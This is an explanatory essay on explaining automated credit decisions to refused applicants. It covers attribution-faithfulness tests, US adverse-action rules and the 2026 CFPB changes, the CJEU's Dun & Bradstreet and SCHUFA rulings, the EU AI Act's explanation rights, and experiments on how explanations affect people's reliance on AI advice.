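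| Reasons in the notice | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and credit checks | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Late payments and credit use | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The second notice is more faithful than the first by the first test, but less faithful by the second test. Both results are valid because the second notice better identifies what the applicant could fix, while the first better identifies problems that would count against her on their own.

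A single test can even disagree with itself. Infidelity treats the attributions as predictions of how the score will change, and takes the average squared error:

Infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Dana's Shapley values predict that restoring her income to the first reference applicant's would add 15 points and that restoring her debt would add 10. The actual gains are 20 and 15, so each squared error is 25. For restoring both, the prediction of 25 is correct. An alternative explanation could report the gains from changing each input alone, 20 and 15. These are exact for single changes but predict 35 for the double change, a squared error of 100. The Shapley values have a lower average squared error if the test includes all three changes equally often (about 17 against 33), but a higher one if it includes only single changes (25 against 0). A 2026 workshop paper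 on image classifiers, listed by the research centre MCML, also reports that versions of one metric can lead to inconsistent conclusions.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct test of faithfulness, because people can check an explanation only if it has a definite meaning. A list of reasons could mean that the decision depended on these factors, or that they were enough to produce it. They think the purpose of the explanation should decide which meaning to test. If a notice is meant to help people find errors, that is a reason not to divide up joint effects as Shapley values do. But they don't propose ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone, because that rule also fails. If a model applies a penalty when either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter.

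This is a reasonable position, but it leaves a lot to the lender's judgement, and the lender may not want applicants to object. A lender with several defensible explanations can pick the one that is hardest to dispute. The lender could also cheat. Popoola and Sheppard cite work in which researchers manipulated the output of SHAP and another method, LIME, to make discriminatory models look fair.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

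So far the model has stayed the same, but a lender could usually have chosen from many models that predict about equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and the reasons for a decision may differ between them.

To demonstrate this, Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores with a known formula:

Score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

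Inquiries are credit checks, delinquencies are late payments, and utilisation is the share of available credit in use. Li trained five kinds of model on the data and calculated Shapley values for each. All five had low error. The numbers below are the average size of each input's contribution.

| Model | Inquiries | History | Utilisation | Delinquencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 37.5 | 31.25 | 25 | 24 |
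| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24 | 22.4 |
| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 36.5 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Recurrent network | 41.8 | 31.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 |

All five models ranked inquiries first and history second, but two of them wrongly ranked delinquencies above utilisation. I would not make too much of this, because the true contributions of those two inputs are almost equal and a small error can swap them. A lender giving two reasons based on these averages would give the same two whichever model it used. Li argues that the differences can only grow with real data, where relationships are more complicated. That seems likely, but this simulation does not test it. It also reports averages, and the reasons for an individual near the pass mark could vary more.

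The consequences are more serious when equally good models reach different decisions. If an equally accurate model would have approved Dana's loan, she would have stronger grounds for complaint than any list of reasons could give her.

### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the duty was meant to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. It was also meant to educate applicants, so that they could improve their applications or correct mistakes.

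Regulation B, which implements the act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains. Under the regulation, which BankersOnline reproduces, the lender can't just cite its internal standards or a score that was too low.

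The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds several details:

- The lender must disclose the principal reasons, and more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. If it used a scoring system, they must be factors that the system scored.
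- The lender must not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

These rules would prevent some of the failures above. A lender could not cite the district in a notice if its model used only income. But the lender could list only "income" and "debt" in Dana's notice, without telling her that paying off the debt wouldn't be enough or that an income of $57,000 would be.

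The regulation also doesn't require any particular way of selecting the reasons. In the CFPB's two examples, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of applicants who only just passed or of all applicants. The CFPB also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results to either example. This works well enough for a simple scorecard, in which every factor has its own points. But with a model like Dana's, where the effect of income depends on debt, the choice of comparison group can change the main reason.

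The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in a final rule on April 22, 2026. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists three changes. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The law firm Husch Blackwell says the rule takes effect on July 21 and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. On May 27, two fair lending nonprofits and two consultancies sued to overturn the rule, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

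Lenders must still give reasons under the April rule, as Shanklin and colleagues confirm, but applicants can do less with them. Suppose a lender repeatedly cites length of residence in its notices, and this factor excludes far more immigrants than other applicants. Under the effects test, that pattern could have supported a discrimination claim. Under the new rule, an applicant would need evidence that the lender treated her differently because of her origin. A second rule, on May 1, removed reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must collect on small business loans, so such patterns will be harder to find in that data.

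The CFPB had already withdrawn two relevant circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The first, from 2022, made clear that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty to give accurate reasons as any other lender. The second, from 2023, covered the use of sample forms. Their withdrawal did not exempt AI, because the act, the regulation and the official interpretation still apply to every lender. A guide by the consumer law group NCLC (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Federal banking agencies have also adopted more flexible guidance on how banks manage model risk, according to Burlingham in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*.

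### Whether the decision was wrong

Dana may think that she would have repaid the loan and that the lender made a mistake, so she may not want advice on how to qualify next time. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanation methods cannot show that the lender made a mistake. They distinguish recourse, in which the applicant accepts the decision and tries to change her circumstances, from contestability, in which she argues that the decision was wrong.

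A loan refusal can be wrong in two senses. In the stronger sense, the applicant would have repaid. In the weaker sense, her true details put her chance of repaying above the lender's threshold, but the lender refused her because its model or data was inaccurate. Even a perfect model would still refuse some people who would have repaid, because it can't predict every event that affects repayment, such as a job loss or a lottery win.

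People usually try to find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three such comparisons and prove what follows from each, assuming that common sense is right:

| Method | What it produces | Common-sense rule it might violate | What a violation proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A similar applicant with a different decision | Similar people should get the same decision | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |
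| LIME | A simple linear model that imitates the real one near the applicant | More of a good thing shouldn't hurt | An inaccurate prediction somewhere nearby |
| Anchors | Conditions that almost guarantee the decision for similar people | Certain facts should be enough for approval | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |

"Nearby" means among possible applicants with similar details. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. That would be odd, and the model is probably wrong about someone similar, but it may still be right about this applicant. Or suppose the lender refuses an applicant earning $56,900 and accepts one earning $57,000, both with Dana's debt. If people that similar should get the same decision, one decision is wrong, but we can't tell which. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding one nearby is weak evidence that a particular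 refusal was wrong.

The proofs don't cover ordinary Shapley values, but Dana's attributions have the same weakness. They divide up the model's score without showing whether it is right, so the lender could calculate −15 and −10 correctly from a model that badly misjudges her chance of repaying.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trained 100 models by the same procedure, choosing at random among equally reasonable settings, and 30 of them would approve Dana. Then 70 models are wrong if she should get the loan and 30 are wrong if she should not, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This minimum can never exceed 50%, so it is a reason to review the decision, not proof of a mistake. Dana's complaint would be strongest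 if most of the other models approved her and the lender happened to use one that did not.

The second is incorrect data. If the lender took Dana's income from an old payslip and she now earns $60,000, the correct score is 55, and by its own standards the lender should reverse its decision. If it had instead overstated her debt by $20,000, the correct score would be 50 and the refusal would stand. To find out whether an error changed the decision, she needs to see the values the lender used and try corrected ones in the model. An attribution alone would not reveal either error. The woman whose dogs' prescriptions raised her overdose score likewise needed to see the prescriptions.

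The third is relevant evidence the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. No model is available to calculate how much this should count, so Dana would have to persuade someone at the lender who has the authority to overrule the score.

There are practical objections. Training many models costs money, letting applicants test the model could expose trade secrets, and reading extra evidence takes staff time. The proposal also works best when the lender wants to know about its mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that in many disputes the lender does not, and they leave open who should provide the evidence or mediate when the lender's and applicant's interests conflict.

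Their standard is also demanding. An explanation that does not prove a decision wrong can still lead an applicant to check the right part of her record, and they accept that it may be a starting point. But it is of little use if she can't investigate further. A US notice, for example, can list Dana's income as a reason for the denial without including the income figure the lender had on file. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to see that figure and much of the other evidence they would need.

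## A refused phone contract and European law

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which found that she was not creditworthy enough. The customer, known in court documents as CK, wanted to know how D&B had reached that result. Her dispute went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

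CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them, whereas US lending rules do not require a refusal notice to include that data. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK this information. D&B had told her only that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data, and it went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this explanation did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but D&B told her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing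 the ruling, refused her request to enforce it because it thought D&B had already complied.

CK challenged the council's refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court, which now had to work out exactly what D&B should hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data D&B had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK had received for each factor
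- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to supply the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the rest was true. She had good reason to check, because the information D&B had given her showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

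The Vienna court asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" must contain, and whether it must allow the person to challenge the decision and check that the information is accurate. It also asked what should happen when the information includes trade secrets or other people's data.

### When a score is itself a decision

D&B had produced the credit assessment, and the phone operator had refused CK a contract based on it. This distinction matters because the right to information about the logic applies to automated decisions as Article 22 of the GDPR defines them, meaning those based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The CJEU suspended CK's case while it considered, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), whether a score could be such a decision.

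A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain it but generally couldn't, because it lacks the information. The agency that calculated the score has the information but would not have to explain anything. The gynaecologist who dropped a patient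 because of her overdose score was in much the same position as the bank.

The ruling also made such scores harder to justify. Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, people must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The law is less clear when staff depart from the score fairly often. The CJEU did not need to set a threshold, because the banks in OQ's case almost never departed from the score. A bank whose employees overrule one low score in five might argue that it does not draw strongly on the score, and a court would have to decide whether it does.

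### What a meaningful explanation contains

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible.

The judges first looked at the word "meaningful", which the GDPR's official translations render differently. The Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it must be important. The German and English words can mean both that the information is understandable and that it has some value. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another, so even accurate information would fail if people could not understand it or had no use for it.

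The CJEU then considered what the information is for. Article 22 gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, and they cannot make full use of either right without understanding the reasons for the decision. The court concluded that the main purpose of the information is to let people exercise these rights, and that Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives them a genuine right to an explanation. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that scholars had disagreed about whether the GDPR contained such a right, partly because it mentions an explanation explicitly only in a recital, part of the law's introduction.

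The purpose also explains why handing over the algorithm is not enough. The CJEU said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. Even a very simple formula can be useless to the person it concerns. Suppose, for example, that D&B gave each person a value from 0 to 100 for age, sex and address, and passed anyone who scored 60 or more on this formula:

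Score = (age value + sex value + address value) / 3

"Equal weighting" would describe this formula accurately, but CK could know the whole formula and still not know why she failed. If D&B told her that her values were 70 for age, 80 for sex and 15 for address, she could work out that her score was 55 and see that her address was the main problem. She could then object that D&B had an old address, or that her neighbourhood is a poor predictor of whether she will pay a €10 bill.

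The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation. In the example, she would have passed with an address worth 30 points.

CK would also have passed if her age had earned 85 points. If older people get more points, D&B could truthfully tell her that she would have been accepted if she were ten years older, without mentioning her address. The judgment does not specify which changes a company must describe. A court could reject this explanation because it does not help her contest the decision, but the judges would first have to find out about the address.

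The word "actually" in the ruling makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a clear account of some other calculation would not be enough. If D&B had not given CK the profile it prepared for the phone operator, she could demand it. If that profile's result differed from the one D&B had reported to her, D&B would also have to explain the difference.

The CJEU added that the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. This could be a problem for companies that use models nobody can interpret, because they would probably have to rely on post hoc explanations. Rudin argues that such explanations can never match the model completely, and the court did not specify how close the match has to be.

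European law also supplies some of the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues think a person needs to show a decision was wrong. If Dana, the invented loan applicant, lived in the EU, she could see the income figure the lender had used, because the general right of access covers her personal data. If she had a signed contract for a better-paid job, she could raise it under her right to express her view. But the judgment would not require the lender to check whether other, equally accurate models would have approved her.

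### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a country cannot decide in advance how access and secrecy will balance in every case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. Protecting secrets can justify withholding some information but should not result in withholding all of it.

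This is a sensible compromise because the company no longer decides alone what to keep secret. Even if CK never sees the formula, she can benefit from a judge's knowledge of it.

However, the arrangement depends on officials who can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Vienna's city council was satisfied with an explanation that a court had already found inadequate, and the Vienna Administrative Court needed an expert to tell it what to ask for. That court also asked the CJEU whether a judge could independently check that D&B's information was accurate. The CJEU's answer covers weighing the interests but sets out no procedure for checking. A judge who has the formula, the data and the score could still repeat the calculation.

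It is also slow. The judgment in Luxembourg came more than five years after the final Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and few people would persist that long over a €10 phone contract. Even then her dispute was not settled, because the CJEU answers questions of EU law and leaves the national court to decide the case, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The CJEU's answers do bind other national courts that face a similar issue, so the next customer should have an easier time.

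### Three rights to an explanation

The GDPR right does not cover many decisions in which a person plays a real part. Two newer EU laws can apply to these decisions. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers loans and similar credit. The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. Its strictest general rules are for high-risk systems. Many of these are listed in Annex III, which includes systems used in credit scoring, employment, education and law enforcement.

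| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The deployer |
| Who can ask for it | Anyone subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A person who is significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III system and considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
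| What it must cover | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Does it apply if a person makes the final decision? | Only if that person draws strongly on an automated result | Yes | Yes |
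| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026, through national laws | 2 August 2026, but probably with little effect before 2 December 2027 |

The directive is the most useful of the three for someone refused a loan. As Górski points out, automated processing only has to be involved in the assessment, so the applicant doesn't have to argue about how strongly the lender relied on a score. But the directive would not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract is not a loan.

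Article 86 covers a wider range of decisions, but it excludes AI systems used in critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring at all, since the directive already provides a right to an explanation. This may go slightly too far, because Article 86 ceases to apply only "to the extent" that another law grants the right. An applicant could still rely on it for whatever the directive leaves out, if anything.

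In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and most of the resulting duties. For Annex III systems, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, and the postponement does not mention it. Article 86 therefore applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists as unchanged.

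But another amendment may mean that Article 86 applies to almost nothing for now. Under the new Article 111, the AI Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was already on the market or in use before the Chapter III date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. For Annex III systems, that date is 2 December 2027. On a literal reading, a company that starts using a scoring system today does not have to give explanations under Article 86 unless the system is significantly redesigned on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a redesign. A court might read Article 111 more narrowly, because the legislators did not change the date when Article 86 takes effect.

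The amending regulation changes the AI Act but not the GDPR. It was the AI part of a larger package that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The package also contained proposals to amend the GDPR, including Article 22. Changes to that article could affect which automated decisions are lawful, and perhaps when people can claim an explanation.

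### What the AI Act requires for users

Article 13 of the AI Act also requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough that deployers, the people who use it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's provider must supply instructions that cover its purpose, capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

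These articles mostly serve the arguments from trust and error-finding. They give a bank employee grounds to doubt a score, but give the applicant no right to see the instructions. They also partly reflect sociotechnical design, because they cover the overseer's training and authority as well as the model. However, an employee who knows about automation bias may still defer to the score, and one with full authority to override it may have too many cases to do so.

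The law does not prescribe a method for producing explanations. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to help companies choose one. They identified the properties an explanation needs under different articles of the AI Act and rated ten common methods from 1 to 5 on each property:

| Method | Names only inputs that influenced the output | Leaves out no input that influenced it | Gives similar explanations for similar cases |
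|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DiCE, a counterfactual method | 5 | 3 | 1 |

DiCE's low rating is a concern because the CJEU suggested a counterfactual as a suitable explanation for CK. If two customers with nearly identical records received quite different accounts of what would have changed the result, both accounts could be true, but the customers would struggle to compare their cases.

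The scores are rough. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT propose initial scores, then revised them using the research literature. They say the scores are meaningful only for comparing the methods in the study, and warn that a high compliance score does not prove an explanation is lawful. A lender also cannot use SHAP's high scores to decide which two or three inputs to mention in a short notice.

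### Whether people need an explanation or a justification

Górski thinks the law should require something other than a technical explanation. He argues that explainable AI was developed for engineers, who use it to find bugs and improve models. Consumers need knowledge they can act on, and a list of weights does not give them that. In his earlier research, lawyers who saw the passages an AI system had marked as important were unsure how to interpret them. He calls it a "regulatory fiction" when a company formally complies with a duty to explain but its customers learn nothing useful.

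Górski proposes "justifiable AI" instead. A justification would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and show how the decision follows from them. He compares this to a court judgment. A judge must give reasons for her decision, but nobody expects her to describe which neurons fired while she made it. If she relied on an expert, she cannot just say that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should have to meet a similar standard.

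The comparison is helpful, and the CJEU agrees with part of it, since it also rejected formulas as explanations. But a judgment works partly because a higher court can examine the reasons and the evidence, whereas a bank's customer has only what the bank tells her. If the bank may give reasons that do not describe how it reached the decision, it can give respectable reasons for almost any decision. D&B could have told CK that the operator requires customers to be creditworthy and that she was not. This justification of sorts would have hidden the role of her address in our example and the real contradiction between the score she was shown and the profile behind the refusal.

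The danger is greater if a machine writes the justification. Górski suggests that language models could write them from the details of a case and the output of technical explanation methods. He recognises that the models might invent facts, and plans to add logical rules based on expert knowledge of the scoring system. The rules could prevent some false statements, but the justification could still leave out the factor that decided the case.

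A faithful explanation does not show that a decision was right. If CK learns that her address lowered her score, whether she has a good objection depends on the rules about addresses. German law, which the CJEU quotes in the SCHUFA judgment, allows companies to use a credit score only if a recognised statistical method shows that the data behind it are relevant to the behaviour it predicts. The data may not consist exclusively of addresses. The German court doubted that these provisions were compatible with the GDPR. Under rules like these, CK would need an explanation to discover that her address mattered, and D&B would then need to justify using it. A company should have to give both an explanation and a justification, and the justification should refer to the factors that actually produced the result.

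The CJEU's reasoning also suggests testing explanations by their effect on appeals, if their main purpose is to let people contest decisions. Better explanations might lead to more appeals, but they could also lead to fewer, since some people would give up after learning that the decision was correct, and others might give up because the reasons sounded authoritative.

Suppose a company refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly. Without explanations, 30 people appeal more or less at random, and 6 of them were wrongly refused. With explanations, only 15 appeal. If 12 of these were wrongly refused, the explanations have doubled the number of mistakes that reach a reviewer and halved the reviewer's work. If only 3 were, the explanations have discouraged people who had good objections. The company would see the same fall in appeals either way. To find out which had happened, someone would have to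 review a sample of the uncontested refusals.

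## Experiments on explanations and reliance

A loan officer who sees an applicant's score has to decide whether to rely on it. If the argument from trust is right, an explanation should make her more likely to accept a correct score and to reject a wrong one.

In a 2004 review of research on how people work with automated systems, John Lee and Katrina See argued that people's trust in a machine should match its reliability, and their formulation became standard. People who trust a machine too much miss its mistakes, and those who trust it too little ignore its good advice. Trust should also vary with the situation, because a machine can be good at one task and poor at another. They recommended showing users how the machine works in terms they can follow, and researchers in explainable AI likewise hope that explanations will help people match their trust to a system's reliability.

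Experimenters can't observe trust directly, so most measure reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A loan officer may rely on a score she distrusts because overruling it requires filling in a form.

### Two rates

In many of these experiments, people answer a question alone, see the AI's answer and then give a final answer. The most informative cases are those in which either the person's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both. Researchers calculate two rates from these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, uses "relative AI reliance" for how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right, and "relative self-reliance" for how often they keep their own answer when they were right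 and the AI was wrong.

Suppose an experiment produces 50 such cases without explanations and 50 with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 21 of 30 (70%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Right in the end | 33 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Explanations give people two more right answers here, but they would lead to fewer if the AI were less accurate. If it were right in only 20 of these cases and wrong in 30, then at the same rates people would get 32 right without explanations (14 + 18) and 30 with them (18 + 12), which is no more than they could get by ignoring the AI.

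If the AI is right in *a* cases and the person in *b*, these explanations change the number of right answers by 0.2*a* − 0.2*b*. They help when the AI is right more often than the person and hurt when it is right less often.

The explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad in either version. Without explanations, people accepted 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, a gap of 30 percentage points. With explanations, they accepted 90% and 60%, so the gap stayed the same. Explanations raised acceptance by 20 points whether the advice was right or wrong, which the final scores alone would not show.

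Real experiments have produced similar results. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples switched correctly more often than people who saw only which inputs mattered, but held firm less often than people who saw no explanation. Both effects are very uncertain in size. The first could be anywhere from under 1 to 33 percentage points, and the second from 1 to 25.

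### Explanations and agreement

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI alone in these experiments was more accurate than people working either without it or with it. Participants would have done even better by accepting all of the AI's advice, so explanations could have raised their accuracy just by making them agree with the AI more often.

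Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether 50 reviews, of beers or of books, were positive or negative, and the AI was right about 84% of the reviews. The third used 20 questions from the admission test for American law schools, and the AI answered 65% correctly. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. For the law school questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

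On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. That small difference could easily be chance, and explanations didn't significantly improve results on the other tasks either.

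The average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and law school questions it lowered their accuracy when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there, so participants learned to rely on the AI less.

Bansal and colleagues' results weaken the argument from trust, because a plain statement of confidence worked as well as an explanation. They also conflict with DARPA's user studies, in which, according to Turek, explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues' results deserve more weight because their figures are published, while Turek's briefing doesn't include the figures from DARPA's studies.

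As a remedy, they also tried having the AI present the case for its second choice as well as its first when it was unsure. People agreed with it less often in those cases, as they should have, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who doubts the AI's answer to a law school question still doesn't know which of the other three answers is correct.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Written explanations made people's decisions more accurate by making them follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, not by helping them catch mistakes. Accuracy improved because the AI was right 75% of the time.

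Some participants could also see whether the two assessments agreed. When they saw agreement, they followed the advice more often, even though the researchers had made the AI right equally often in both cases. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

### A formula people could read

Readable models can cause similar problems. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a simple formula that used either two characteristics (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants could see the formula, and others saw only its predictions. The apartments and predictions were the same for everyone.

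In the first experiment, people who saw the two-characteristic formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. However, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-characteristic model without seeing its formula. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied their model's predictions.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

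In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned there was a model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who were busy with the formula did not notice how odd the apartment was.

These participants understood the model well enough to predict its output but not to know when it was wrong. The researchers knew because they had read the formula, seen how much weight it gave to bathrooms, and designed the odd apartments to exploit this. The specialists who found the asthma error in the pneumonia data were in a similar position.

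### Thinking before seeing the advice

If people don't think hard enough about explanations, designers could make them think harder. Medicine has long used checklists and compulsory pauses for this purpose, and psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds with AI advice. One group had to decide before seeing the advice and could then change their minds. Another waited 30 seconds for the advice, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

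The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the worst ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. These are the results for choosing the ingredient to remove from those meals:

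| | Chose correctly | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | n/a |
| Explained advice, shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Explained advice, with cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people would still have done much better without the AI on the meals where its advice was wrong. Across all the meals, people who had to think first chose correctly 57% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw the advice at once. Since the totals are so close, cognitive forcing must have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (about 67% correct instead of 72%). So it may have made them more sceptical in general rather than better at judging advice.

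Participants found a system more complex if it made them think. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, did worse when it was wrong. This is a problem for a company that chooses between designs by asking its staff which one they like. The systems that made participants think helped those who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't.

### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) were more hopeful in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They proposed that people decide, perhaps without realising it, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone, which would explain why people didn't bother.

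In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained its suggestion by highlighting the path it had taken on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

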